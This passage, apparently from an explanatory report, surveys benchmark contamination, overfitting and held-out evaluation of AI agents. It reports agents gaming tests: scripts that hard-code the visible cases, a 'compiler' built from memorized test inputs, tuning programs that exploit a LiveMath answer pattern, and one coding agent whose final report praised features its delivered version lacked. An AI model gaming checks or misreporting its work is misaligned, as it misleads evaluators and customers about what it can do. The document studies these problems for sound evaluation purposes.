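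The models' ranking barely changed. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they selected only the easiest images from their candidate pool, accuracies returned nearly to their original levels.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did a similar experiment with GSM8k, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The researchers matched these to GSM8k in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. Accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Nearly all versions of Phi and Mistral did worse, while leading models such as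 GPT, Claude and Gemini showed little or no drop.

Models that assigned a higher probability to the original GSM8k text also tended to have larger drops in score (Spearman's $r^2$ was 0.36), which suggests that they had memorized part of the test. But a model could memorize some problems and still be able to do mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems.

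The two studies point to different degrees of overfitting partly because the models could overfit in different ways. Image researchers mostly used the test set to choose between models, which inflates scores slowly when the test is large. By the formula for the best single sheet, picking the best of a million fixed candidates on ImageNet's original set of 50,000 images would inflate the score by at most about 1.2 points. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, picking from even a thousand candidates could inflate it by up to 8 points. Language models can also overfit more directly, because their developers collect training text from the internet, where the test questions may appear with answers.

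It is less certain why leading models avoided overfitting. Their developers may have filtered training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without signs of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

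### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, with three software engineers reviewing each candidate task. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations caused the remaining failures.

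It examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of one particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't request. One description covers a single bug, while the tests cover three.
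- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult tasks. Still, 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks is 82, or 16.4% of all 500. An honest agent that solved every other task would score 83.6%, only a little above the best score at the time. Dong and colleagues report that the top ten agents together have solved 91% of the tasks, so together they must have passed at least about 37 that OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty. Lucky guesses, contamination or mistakes in the audit could explain this.

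OpenAI found direct evidence of contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three models reproduced the reference fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5 could see the reference fix and could have given hints, so a separate model checked the strongest cases for hints. The experiment shows that each model had seen some of the tasks, but it did not measure how many points this added to the model's score.

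Unfair tests and memorized fixes make each other worse. An unfair test rejects a good solution from a model that has only the task description, but accepts one from a model that has memorized the original fix. Near the top of the leaderboard, where models already solve most of the fair tasks, memorization can determine which model ranks higher.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. In July 2026, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Leading models' scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's automated review judged 27.4% of the 731 tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. The two reviews differed most over tests that checked too little and could pass incomplete solutions. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the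 automated review did so in 4.1%.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), from Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired or removed 480 of the tasks. For every revised instruction, a second engineer had to solve the task from the text alone. The new version also blocks internet access, so agents can't download the original fix. The best agent scored 99.4% on the new version's 642 tasks. This suggests that faulty tasks caused many earlier failures, though agents had also improved and the clearer instructions may have made some tasks easier.

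### Coding agents on altered and hidden tests

DeepSWE avoids one source of contamination because its authors wrote all 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects concerned, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Developers can still train on similar tasks. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, therefore changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the tests to match. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two agents in the same harness:

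| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

They regard the drops as a sign of overfitting, but the altered tasks may be harder than the originals. The two models lost similar amounts, as would be expected if greater difficulty caused the drops, and the experiment includes no human solve rates to help compare the difficulty of the two sets of tasks.

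In their second experiment, the researchers looked for recalled answers. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests agents on command-line tasks, using tests the agents cannot see. A judge model checked whether agents stated rules from those tests that appeared neither in the instructions nor in anything the agent had read during the run. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the figures were 34 of 66 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for its predecessor.

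Kimi may have guessed some of these rules. In one case, it stated the vocal ranges that the hidden test required for a four-part chorale, but music textbooks contain similar ranges. In an earlier experiment, Schaeffer and Räuker edited task files to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 continued to follow the old rule. Guessing is a less likely explanation for this result, because a capable model should follow a written instruction over its own guess.

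Qin and colleagues also found test questions in base models, which are models before the training that turns them into assistants. When they let ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base keep writing after it had answered a question, it often produced the next questions in the test and their answers. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, an older programming benchmark, including a spelling mistake. Counting every reproduced example as wrong lowered its average score over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. This calculation is deliberately harsh, since the model could probably have solved some of the examples without having seen them. But any agent built on such a model has the same contamination.

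Agents can also overfit their work to the cases they test it on during a run. In *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), agents spend hours on engineering tasks such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, and can test their solutions on provided cases. A separate program then scores the final version on hidden cases. On average, scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases, and the agents overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points. The 18-point drop can't all be attributed to overfitting, because some hidden cases were designed to differ from the provided ones and may be harder. To measure how much of the drop is due to difficulty, an evaluator could take a reference solution that nobody had tuned to the provided cases and score it on both sets of cases.

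### Are the new tasks simply harder?

Scores can drop on new tasks for reasons other than overfitting, as they did for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues used several controls to test for this. In one, people who had not helped write the problems solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from the new set, GSM1k, in 15 minutes, so the new problems were about as hard for people, or slightly easier. In another, people tried to spot the one new problem among four old ones and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

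These checks don't guarantee that the two benchmarks are equally hard for a model. Only 14 people took the timed test, and a change that people hardly notice can cause a model to make mistakes. The researchers therefore also tested two models from before GSM8k's publication, which could not have trained on it, and found little difference between their scores on the two benchmarks. Both models were weak, though, and the score of a model that solves very few problems can't drop much.

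Comparing many models fills some of these gaps. Suppose two models both score 80% on a public benchmark, but one scores 68% on new tasks and the other 77%. Both models face the same tasks, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the nine-point difference. The GSM1k results show this pattern, with some model families scoring well below others that had similar GSM8k scores. In OWE-Bench, scores on provided and hidden cases differed by 10 to 22 points for ten of eleven models, but by 35 for Gemini 4 Argon. However hard the hidden cases were, this model's solutions seem to have relied unusually heavily on the provided ones.

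The models being compared need similar public scores, because harder images lower a weak model's score more than a strong one's. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 points and one of the weakest lost 12.5, although Recht and colleagues found no sign that the weaker model had overfitted more. The comparison also can't detect overfitting that all the models share, for instance because every developer trained on the same public code.

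Task dates provide a similar control. An agent may do worse on tasks newer than its training data because it had memorized older ones, or because tasks became harder around that time. If several models have different training cutoffs and each model's score falls at its own cutoff, memorization is a much better explanation.

An evaluator can test for recalled answers by comparing a model's performance on benchmark material with its performance on similar material from elsewhere. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites work by Liang and colleagues, who found that leading models reproduce SWE-bench fixes far more often than they reproduce matched code from outside the benchmark. If the fixes were merely easy to guess, the models should have reproduced the matched code about as often.

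## Tests on held-out tasks: what to hold out and how

Builders can't tune a workflow to tasks they never see, so the shop could set some requests aside before anyone works on the instructions and use them only for the final test. Which requests to set aside depends on what the shop wants to show. Success on 59 unseen refunds is good evidence about next week's refunds but poor evidence about warranty claims.

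### Four levels of generality

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue that the more general an agent's purpose, the more the held-out tasks should differ from the tasks its builder could see. They distinguish four levels of generality and count how many existing benchmarks had a suitable holdout at each level. The refund examples are not from their paper.

| Level of generality | What to hold out | Example for the refund agent | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
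|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific: one task under stable conditions | New samples from the same distribution | Unseen returns from the same month's traffic | 1 of 2 |
| Task-specific: one task, even if conditions change | Samples from a different distribution | Returns under a new deadline or with a redesigned order database | 4 of 10 |
| Domain-general: any task in one domain | Whole tasks | Warranty claims, if the builder saw only returns and exchanges | 3 of 18 |
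| General-purpose: tasks in many domains | Whole domains | Airline bookings or payroll | 0 of 3 |

In older machine learning research, the first two rows were usually enough, because an image classifier only classifies images. People give an agent jobs its builder didn't anticipate, so a claim that it "can do customer service" requires a test on kinds of request the builder never worked with.

Of the 33 benchmarks, 17 had no holdout and no announced plan for one. Another eight had or planned one, but not at the right level. The remaining eight qualified, though under a generous rule that counted a stated plan to create a suitable holdout. The paper's first version, *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), covered only 17 benchmarks, so its figures differ. These counts are now dated, and some newer benchmarks do better. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, whose public tasks OpenAI audited, has 731 public tasks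 from 11 software projects, 858 held-out tasks from 12 other projects, and 276 tasks from the code of 18 startups. Tuning an agent to the quirks of the public projects would do little to improve its results on the other tasks.

A case from the survey shows why the level matters. WebArena tests web agents on 812 tasks, using copies of sites such as Reddit and GitLab. The leading agent at the time, STeP, solved 35.8% of them, over 10 percentage points more than the next best, partly by using fixed procedures for the benchmark's own tasks. To open a user's profile, for example, it added "/user/" and the person's name to the web address. Kapoor and colleagues point out that this would stop working if the site changed its addresses and would be useless on a different site. They don't accuse STeP's developers of cheating, since the goal was to build reusable procedures for tasks known in advance.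 But a company choosing a web agent could easily have misread the score, and WebArena had no held-out tasks to check it against.

Wider claims are also harder to test. Suppose the shop holds out 90 requests, 30 each for warranty claims, address changes and gift-card problems. If the agent's success rate has a standard deviation of 30 points between kinds of task (an invented figure), the average over these three kinds has a standard error of at least 17 points as an estimate for customer service in general. More requests of the same three kinds wouldn't bring it below 17.

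### The procedure step by step

1. *Name the distribution.* The shop writes down which requests count, in what proportions they arrive, and what counts as success. If it decides this after seeing the results, it will be tempted to reclassify some failures as "not really refunds".

2. *Split the tasks before any tuning.* The split should be random within the level that the claim requires, and related tasks should stay together. If the shop has five requests about the same order, all five belong on the same side, or the builder will learn details of the held-out ones. A builder who wants to choose between several candidate workflows also needs a third set of tasks. *FlowScout* (2026), which presents a system that generates workflows, uses one set of requests to guide the generation, a second to evaluate candidates during the search and a third for the final test. A further set, the same size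 as the third, involves tools that the system has not seen, so the experiment tests two levels of generality at once.

3. *Hide the tasks and the grader.* The builder should not see the held-out requests, their answers, the grader's code or the trajectories. A builder who knows what the grader overlooks, such as the customer's confirmation, may leave it out. The grader should also be hard to fool. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), it reads only the files that an agent leaves behind, so an agent can't earn points by describing work it hasn't done. Cole and colleagues went further when they built OWE-Bench. They told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the engineering work, and gave some of them the grader's source code.

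4. *Freeze the workflow.* This includes the model version, instructions, tools, stored memory and control code. The shop should test that exact version and not rely on the builder's description of it. In one case from AgentSWE, a benchmark described below, a coding agent's final report praised features from its fourth round of work. The version it delivered came from the third round and didn't have them.

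5. *Test once.* The shop can run each held-out task several times, as long as it changes nothing between runs. But once the builder has looked at the failures and fixed them, those tasks are development tasks. They are still useful for checking that later edits don't break anything, but the next claim about new requests needs new held-out tasks. A busy shop can take them from next month's traffic.

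6. *Report every attempt.* Crashes and timeouts count as failures. The report should also say how many frozen workflows went through the test, because the best of five will look better than it is. A fair comparison includes the same model without the workflow, ideally with the same computing budget.

The holdout also has to be large enough. A perfect result on 59 requests rules out success rates below 95%, but on six requests it rules out only rates below 61%.

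### AgentSWE: two visible cases, six hidden ones

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues applied most of this procedure to coding agents that build other agents. Their benchmark, AgentSWE, has 25 tasks. In ten, the coding agent (the builder) creates a new agent from a written requirement. In another ten, it adds capabilities to an existing agent. In the last five, it tunes a working agent to score higher on a benchmark.

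For the first two groups, the builder sees the full requirement and two development cases. In one task, it has to build an agent that translates scientific papers and displays the original and the translation side by side. One visible case is a four-page English document with a scanned page, to be translated into Chinese. One hidden case is a two-column paper with a paragraph that continues onto the next page, to be translated into Japanese.

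The builder has eight hours to create a new agent and can submit up to ten versions, receiving scores and comments on the development cases each time. The evaluators then freeze the result and run it on six held-out cases in an isolated environment. Within each group of tasks, all the finished agents call the same language model, so differences between them come from what the builders wrote.

The measure of success is fidelity to the requirement:

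$$F(\hat a; q) = V(\hat a)\cdot \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}_q}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat a(x;E)}\,[\,\mu_q(x, y)\,]$$

Here $\hat a$ is the finished agent, $q$ is the requirement and $\mathcal{X}_q$ is the space of cases the requirement implies. Running the agent on case $x$ in environment $E$ produces the outcome $y$, and $\mu_q$ is a grade from 0 to 1 for how well that outcome satisfies the requirement. $V$ is 0 if the agent fails a basic condition, such as starting up, and 1 otherwise. The formula is the expected success $S$ with partial credit and a validity check.

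Nobody can test every case in $\mathcal{X}_q$, so Wang and colleagues estimate fidelity twice, on the development cases $D$ and on the held-out cases $\bar D$. The gap between the two is

$$F_D - F_{\bar D}.$$

Five builders each attempted the ten creation tasks once. The resulting 50 agents averaged 11.2 out of 100 on held-out cases, and 20 scored zero. The earlier figure of 9.9, for agents whose builders finished development at 90 or above, is the average of 11 of these runs.

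One of the 11 came from the model Qwen3.6, which had to build an agent that analyses business databases. It wrote a 2,073-line script that never called a language model. The script searched each request for phrases from the two visible cases and ran queries written for those cases, with details such as a refund cutoff hard-coded. Over ten rounds, the script's development score rose from 38 to 99 and ended at 96. On five of the six held-out requests, the script stopped after a hundredth of a second because it didn't recognize the type of request. On the sixth, it looked for a table that didn't exist.

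In the five tuning tasks, builders could see 10 to 50 development tasks. Across 25 runs, the tuned agents gained an average of 13.1 points on development tasks but only 1.8 on held-out ones. In nine of those runs, the agent gained on development tasks but lost on held-out ones. On PinchBench, a benchmark of office and research tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote separate instructions for the task categories it could see and used keywords to choose between them. Its agent gained 59.4 points on development tasks and lost 15.1 on held-out ones.

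The small average gain came entirely from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. On the other four benchmarks, held-out scores fell by an average of 1.8 points. BrowseComp also had the most development tasks, 50 compared with 10 or 20 for the others, which may have made it harder to overfit. But only one benchmark had that many, so the kind of task could equally explain the difference.

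Results also varied widely when the same builder repeated a task. GPT-5.6 Sol added a feature to a tutoring agent three times under the same conditions, and the three versions scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on the held-out cases. Anyone who saw only the third would greatly overestimate the builder. A customer who owned the third version might not care, since they wouldn't be using the other two. But a customer who chose it from the three because of its held-out score would need to test it on new cases to find out how good it is.

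### What the gap measures

Overfitting explains only part of the drop from above 90 to 9.9. Selecting runs with high development scores also makes the gap look larger, because some of those scores were high by luck. In a follow-up experiment, Wang and colleagues rebuilt all ten creation tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and gave the finished agents more time per case. Without any selection of runs, the average was 70.3 on development cases and 31.5 on held-out ones, a gap that is still large but about half the size.

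The held-out cases also test parts of the requirement that the visible cases leave out. This is fair to the builder, which has the whole requirement in writing, and it is the right test for a customer who wants all of it met. However, an agent that can translate into Chinese but not Japanese may be unfinished rather than tuned to the Chinese example. Its builder could have run out of time before reaching the part of the requirement that covers Japanese.

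Of the 270 held-out executions in the creation tasks for which Wang and colleagues had traces, 157 (58%) failed a validity check and so produced no result that could be graded. Nearly all of these failed because the agent stopped with an error or ran out of time. Overfitting can cause such failures. Qwen's database script failed the check on all six cases because it was written for the two visible ones. In other runs, the agent's own checks rejected its output, which could also happen to an agent that hadn't been overfitted. The 157 failures therefore can't all be counted as overfitting or all be excluded from it.

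Reading the code would not have identified the agents that failed. When a language model reviewed the source code without running it, agents that later scored zero received an average of 44.2 out of 100, and the others received 45.8. (These averages leave out Qwen's agents, which did badly on both measures.)

The tuning tasks give a cleaner measurement of overfitting because the development and held-out tasks come from the same pool. Comparing each tuned agent with the untuned agent it started from, on both sets, also largely cancels any difference in difficulty between the sets. The tuned agents' gains were 11.3 points smaller on held-out tasks than on development tasks, which is much better evidence of overfitting than the gap in the creation tasks.

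Even here, some of the overfitting came from luck in choosing a version. The evaluators froze whichever of up to five versions had the highest development score. In 19 of the 25 runs, the chosen version was ahead of the runner-up by at most one solved task. Scores were also noisy. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly tested the untuned agents, the standard deviation was between 4.5 and 20.8 points, depending on the benchmark. The remedy for this kind of overfitting is more development tasks or more runs of each. When overfitting comes from instructions written for particular visible tasks, the remedy is to make the instructions more general.

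Cole and colleagues found that the gap depends on how the evaluator chooses the hidden cases. In OWE-Bench, it averaged 10.6 points when the visible and hidden cases were drawn the same way and 23.8 points when they differed by design. Two tasks accounted for much of the larger figure because they required solutions that work on new machines or in new regions. Without them, that average was 9.0 points.

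Development scores were still useful for choosing between attempts. When an agent made eight attempts at a task, the one with the best development score had a hidden score that was on average 6.4 points higher than that of a random pick. Picking the attempt with the best hidden score would have gained about twice as much. A shop can reasonably use development scores to decide which workflow to keep, but it shouldn't expect that workflow to score the same in use.

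Researchers also disagree about what to call the gap. Cole and colleagues call it the "deployment gap". In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) subtract the same two kinds of score but call the result the "reward hacking gap", which suggests that the agent has gamed its tests. In their 30 programming tasks, the visible tests check features one at a time and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might check both in one query. The written specification requires the combinations, so a correct program should pass both sets.

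Some agents in SpecBench gamed the tests. One produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorized test inputs. Others wrote features that worked separately but failed together, which is a common mistake in honest programming. The largest gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger programs have many more interactions between features than the visible tests cover. An evaluator can't tell cheating from an honest mistake by the gap in scores alone, and has to read the code or the trajectory.

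Language models graded AgentSWE's creation and editing tasks, and in both groups the grader came from the same model family as at least one of the builders. This could have favoured some builders over others. It can't explain the low scores in general, because the 157 executions that failed the validity check scored zero before any model graded them. OWE-Bench uses no model graders and also has a large gap.

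Holding out more tasks leaves builders fewer cases to learn from. In a small experiment with three runs per condition, Wang and colleagues varied the number of development cases for two creation tasks. Without any, the PDF translation agents all scored zero on held-out cases. With two, they averaged 34.3, and with four, 33.2. The agents that make slide presentations averaged 4.2 with no cases, 33.5 with two and 15.2 with four. The drop from two to four cases could be chance, but the benefit of having some cases is clear. If a shop has only 70 past requests, holding out 59 leaves the builder only 11 to work with.

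### Partial transfer to new workflows of known types

*FinCUABuild* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a less severe test from finance, tests whether AI agents can create good test tasks for other agents. Each request names a financial workflow and an ability to test. The system has to produce instructions, files, a working software environment and a hidden grader. It must also include an event that changes the task after it starts: new data, a failing tool or a change of policy. A test task qualifies only if it passes every check. For example, a solution that ignores the event must fail, and one that adapts to it must pass.

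The main set has 576 requests. They cover 24 categories with eight workflows each, and every workflow has three versions, one for each kind of event. All three versions stay on the same side of the split, so that a version with a failing tool, for example, doesn't reveal most of a held-out version with a policy change.

On the main set, 31.3% to 41.9% of the system's test tasks qualified, depending on the language model it used. Yang and colleagues then froze the system and gave it 90 held-out requests from three new scenarios: investigating why results differed from budget, handling problem invoices, and checking portfolio risk and compliance. Only 12 of the 90 test tasks (13.3%) qualified.

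Some parts of the job transferred much better than others. The hidden graders averaged at least 86% accuracy in every combination of scenario and event. Policy changes caused the most trouble. Of the 30 test tasks with a policy change, 14 ran correctly from start to finish, but only 2 met all the criteria. A builder could use this difference to decide what to fix, but a single overall score would not have shown it.

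If the 90 results were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the qualification rate would run from 8% to 22%, so the drop from the main set is probably not just chance. The true uncertainty is larger, because the requests come from only 30 workflows in three scenarios. The new scenarios may also be harder. The held-out results cover only this one system, so we can't compare it with an untuned system to estimate how much of the drop comes from difficulty.

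Yang and colleagues describe the result as partial transfer within their existing classification of workflows and say it doesn't extend to entirely new categories. In the refund example, this would be like testing the agent on warranty claims after its builder had worked with returns, exchanges and other after-sales requests. A claim about new categories would require holding out several whole categories and testing another system on them for comparison.

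## Automatically tuned workflows: do the gains survive on new tasks?

Someone improving a workflow by hand can read only a limited number of trajectories. In 2026, developers published many programs that automate this work by having one language model rewrite the harness around another. The gains on development tasks are often large, but they may not carry over to new tasks. In AgentSWE, coding agents that tuned other agents raised scores by 13 points on development tasks but by less than 2 points on held-out tasks.

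### The tuning loop

The standard loop, as Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, leaves the model's weights alone and changes only the harness:

1. *Run the agent.* It attempts every development task with the current harness, and the grader scores each run.
2. *Read the failures.* Another language model, the proposer, reads the trajectories and scores. It can be the same model as the agent's or a stronger one.
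3. *Edit the harness.* The proposer writes one or more new versions, changing the instructions, tools, memory or control code.
4. *Score the new versions* on the same development tasks.
5. *Keep the best scorer*, and start again.

Suppose the refund agent fails the bottle task because it promises the wrong amount. The proposer could add a rule to look up the price in the order database, or it could hard-code $54.04. The loop scores both edits equally, so after many rounds the harness may contain a long list of memorized answers.

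The loop also keeps edits that scored higher only by chance. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured how often this happens on two reading benchmarks and one programming benchmark. They used 200 examples to decide which edits to keep and 300 others to check the decisions. When a loop kept every higher-scoring edit over 30 rounds, an average of 45.6% of the edits it kept brought no improvement.

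Even so, these loops improved scores on the 300 held-out examples by 7.9 to 36.2 points, depending on the benchmark and model. A few good edits can produce gains like these despite many useless ones, particularly if the original harness was poor.

Gao and colleagues propose a stricter rule that treats each edit as a bet. The stake starts at 1, grows when the new version does at least as well as the old one on an example, and shrinks when it does clearly worse. The loop accepts the edit only if the stake reaches a set threshold. This rule cut the share of useless edits to 2.8% but raised the average final gain only from 23.6 to 24.8 points. Two even stricter rules accepted almost no edits and so produced almost no gains. A tuning loop therefore has to tolerate some mistakes to make progress, and someone has to check the final harness on tasks that weren't used to select the edits.

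A test on held-out tasks is easy to spoil by also using those tasks to select the result. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EMHO*, tuned harnesses for simulated robots and held out half of the tasks. They report held-out gains of 8 to 13 points, but each figure is the best held-out score from ten rounds of tuning. Picking the best score inflates the result even if the agent never improves. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of 30 tasks and is tested ten times without changes, its best score will average about 64%. The inflation is smaller when the agent always solves or always fails most of the tasks, but it could account for part of the reported gains.

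### A better harness or more attempts?

Tuning also uses many attempts at the development tasks. Someone who only wants those tasks solved could use the same attempts to solve them directly. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and points out that earlier studies of tuning had left out this comparison.

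Every method could make up to five attempts per task and started with the same minimal harness, in which the model can only type commands. The tuning program was Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), with its search for existing harnesses made for the benchmark switched off. The methods could not see the benchmark's tests in one condition, but in the other they could use the tests as feedback and to pick out a correct solution. The table gives average results for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

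| Use of the budget | Success without the tests | Tasks solved at least once, with the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Five rounds of tuning one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Five rounds of tuning a separate harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

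Without the tests, having the model choose what it considered the best of its five independent solutions beat tuning by almost five points. Tuning one harness for all tasks did slightly worse than making no changes. The proposer had only its own judgement of what had gone wrong, and its changes made the harness more than five points worse for GPT-5.4.

With the tests, repeated attempts again did better. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also compare the 82.0% success rate for independent attempts with the 69.7% that the best tuned harness achieved in a single attempt. That comparison is less fair to tuning, because the 82.0% depends on having five tries and a test that identifies the correct one. A shop has no such test when a new customer writes. It would also have to pay for five attempts at every request, whereas after paying once for tuning it would need only one.

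Tuning can therefore be worthwhile if the improved harness works on new tasks. The researchers tested this by splitting the benchmark into 45 tasks for tuning, 10 for choosing among the resulting harnesses, and 34 held-out tasks. On the held-out tasks, the tuned harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 1.2 points, left GPT-5.4's unchanged, and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 1.4 points.

They interpret this as severe overfitting, but the evidence is too weak to establish that. With 34 tasks and two runs of each, one run changes the success rate by about 1.5 points, so each of the two changes amounts to roughly one run. The test could easily have missed a real improvement of several points. There was also little improvement to lose, since even when the researchers tuned and tested on the same 89 tasks, the tuned harness succeeded on a single attempt only 2.1 points more often than the original.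 The result is better evidence that five rounds of this program barely improved the harness than that they overfitted it to the tasks.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little for a harness to improve, because a capable model with a command line can already solve most of the solvable tasks. They therefore tried long games, which are harder and give an agent more detailed feedback. ARC-AGI-3 consists of visual games whose rules the player must discover. Its score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number a person needs.

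In these games, an agent that could rewrite its own harness as it played did much better than one that could only build on its earlier attempts. With a limit of 2,000 actions, the average score over 25 games rose from 43.3 to 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents wrote useful tools for themselves, such as one that compares successive screens. In five other games, each with a limit of 12 hours, scores rose less, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

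These agents tuned a separate harness for each game and played that game with it. The experiment shows that tuning can help an agent learn one unfamiliar task, which is useful if that task is the goal. It doesn't test whether a harness tuned on one game helps with another.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

A held-out test measures how much of a gain survives on new tasks but doesn't show where the gain came from. Ding and colleagues developed a method called Harness-Delta Attribution to divide the gain into three parts: benchmark-specific shortcuts, extra computation during a run, and everything else.

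The method uses four versions of the agent, all with the same model. $H_0$ is the original harness and $\hat H$ is the tuned one. $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is the original harness with as much computing per task as the tuned one uses. If the tuned harness calls the model ten times per task, for example, the original might make ten attempts and take a majority vote. $\hat H^{\text{neutral}}$ is the tuned harness after an auditor has disabled every shortcut they could find and left the rest in place. If $S$ is the score on the development tasks, the three parts are

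$$\begin{aligned} O &= S(\hat H) - S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}) && \text{(overfitting)}\\ T &= S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0) && \text{(extra computing)}\\ G &= S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) && \text{(remainder)} \end{aligned}$$

The three parts always add up to the whole gain, $S(\hat H) - S(H_0)$. Suppose tuning raises the refund agent's score from 50% to 80%. The original harness reaches 60% with the extra computing, and the tuned harness drops to 65% without its shortcuts. Then 15 of the 30 points come from overfitting and 10 from extra computing, leaving a remainder of 5.

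A language model does most of the analysis. It checks that the gain is statistically significant, then proposes how to match the amount of computing and which parts of the harness to disable. A person reviews both proposals. When Ding and colleagues report the parts of the gain as percentages, they limit each to between 0 and 100 because the raw values can be negative.

They applied the method to 25 combinations of tuning program, benchmark and model. The programs were AHE; Meta-Harness, which rewrites a harness's code; and SkillOpt, which edits only a document of written instructions. Of these combinations, 21 had a significant gain. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain, extra computing for 14%, and the remainder for about 32%. In 14 of the 21, overfitting and extra computing together accounted for more than half of the gain.

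These averages conceal large differences between benchmarks. Grouping the 21 results gives the following average shares:

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra computing | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (listing many varied, creative answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
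| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The overall figure of 54% is high partly because 13 of the 21 results come from ALFWorld and LiveMath. If each benchmark counted equally, overfitting would account for 44%. The last row is the relevant one for judging how much a tuned coding agent has overfitted, but even a large remainder doesn't guarantee that the gain will last.

### A controller that never calls the model

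In ALFWorld, an agent moves around a simulated home by typing commands. A typical task is to find a tomato, heat it and put it on a table. Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer, tuned a harness for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. The success rate on the 50 development games rose from 0% to 100%.

The tuned harness had grown from 66 to 503 lines of code, none of which called the model. It used fixed patterns to extract the object and destination from the task description. A table listed the likely locations of 47 kinds of object, and simple rules sent the agent to the microwave to heat something, the fridge to cool it and the sink to clean it. The graded score did improve, but none of the gain came from Qwen, and Ding and colleagues attributed all of it to overfitting.

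The controller succeeded in 93.3% of 120 new games, so a held-out test would not have raised suspicion. These games included a room and three types of task that were absent from the development games, but every ALFWorld game uses the same objects, appliances and phrasing, which is why the controller still worked. It also had a rule for cooling objects, although no development game required cooling. The proposer probably learned about ALFWorld from its training data and wrote that knowledge into the code.

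Whether this counts as failure depends on which tasks the workflow is meant to handle. For someone who only wants to win ALFWorld games, a free and nearly perfect program is an excellent result. A shop would be just as glad if 50 lines of ordinary code could process its plain returns. But the controller's score is no evidence of how well Qwen would plan chores in a home with different appliances, or even in the same home with differently formatted instructions.

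### An answer that is always right

LiveMath tests research-level mathematics with multiple-choice questions. On 21 of the 35 development questions, one choice is that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. Whenever this choice appears, it is the right answer.

All three tuning programs found the pattern and used it as a shortcut, because that was the easiest way to raise the score. Meta-Harness wrote code that searches for the phrase and returns that choice without calling the model. SkillOpt made the choice the default in its instructions, and AHE added a rule to the prompt telling the agent to prefer it.

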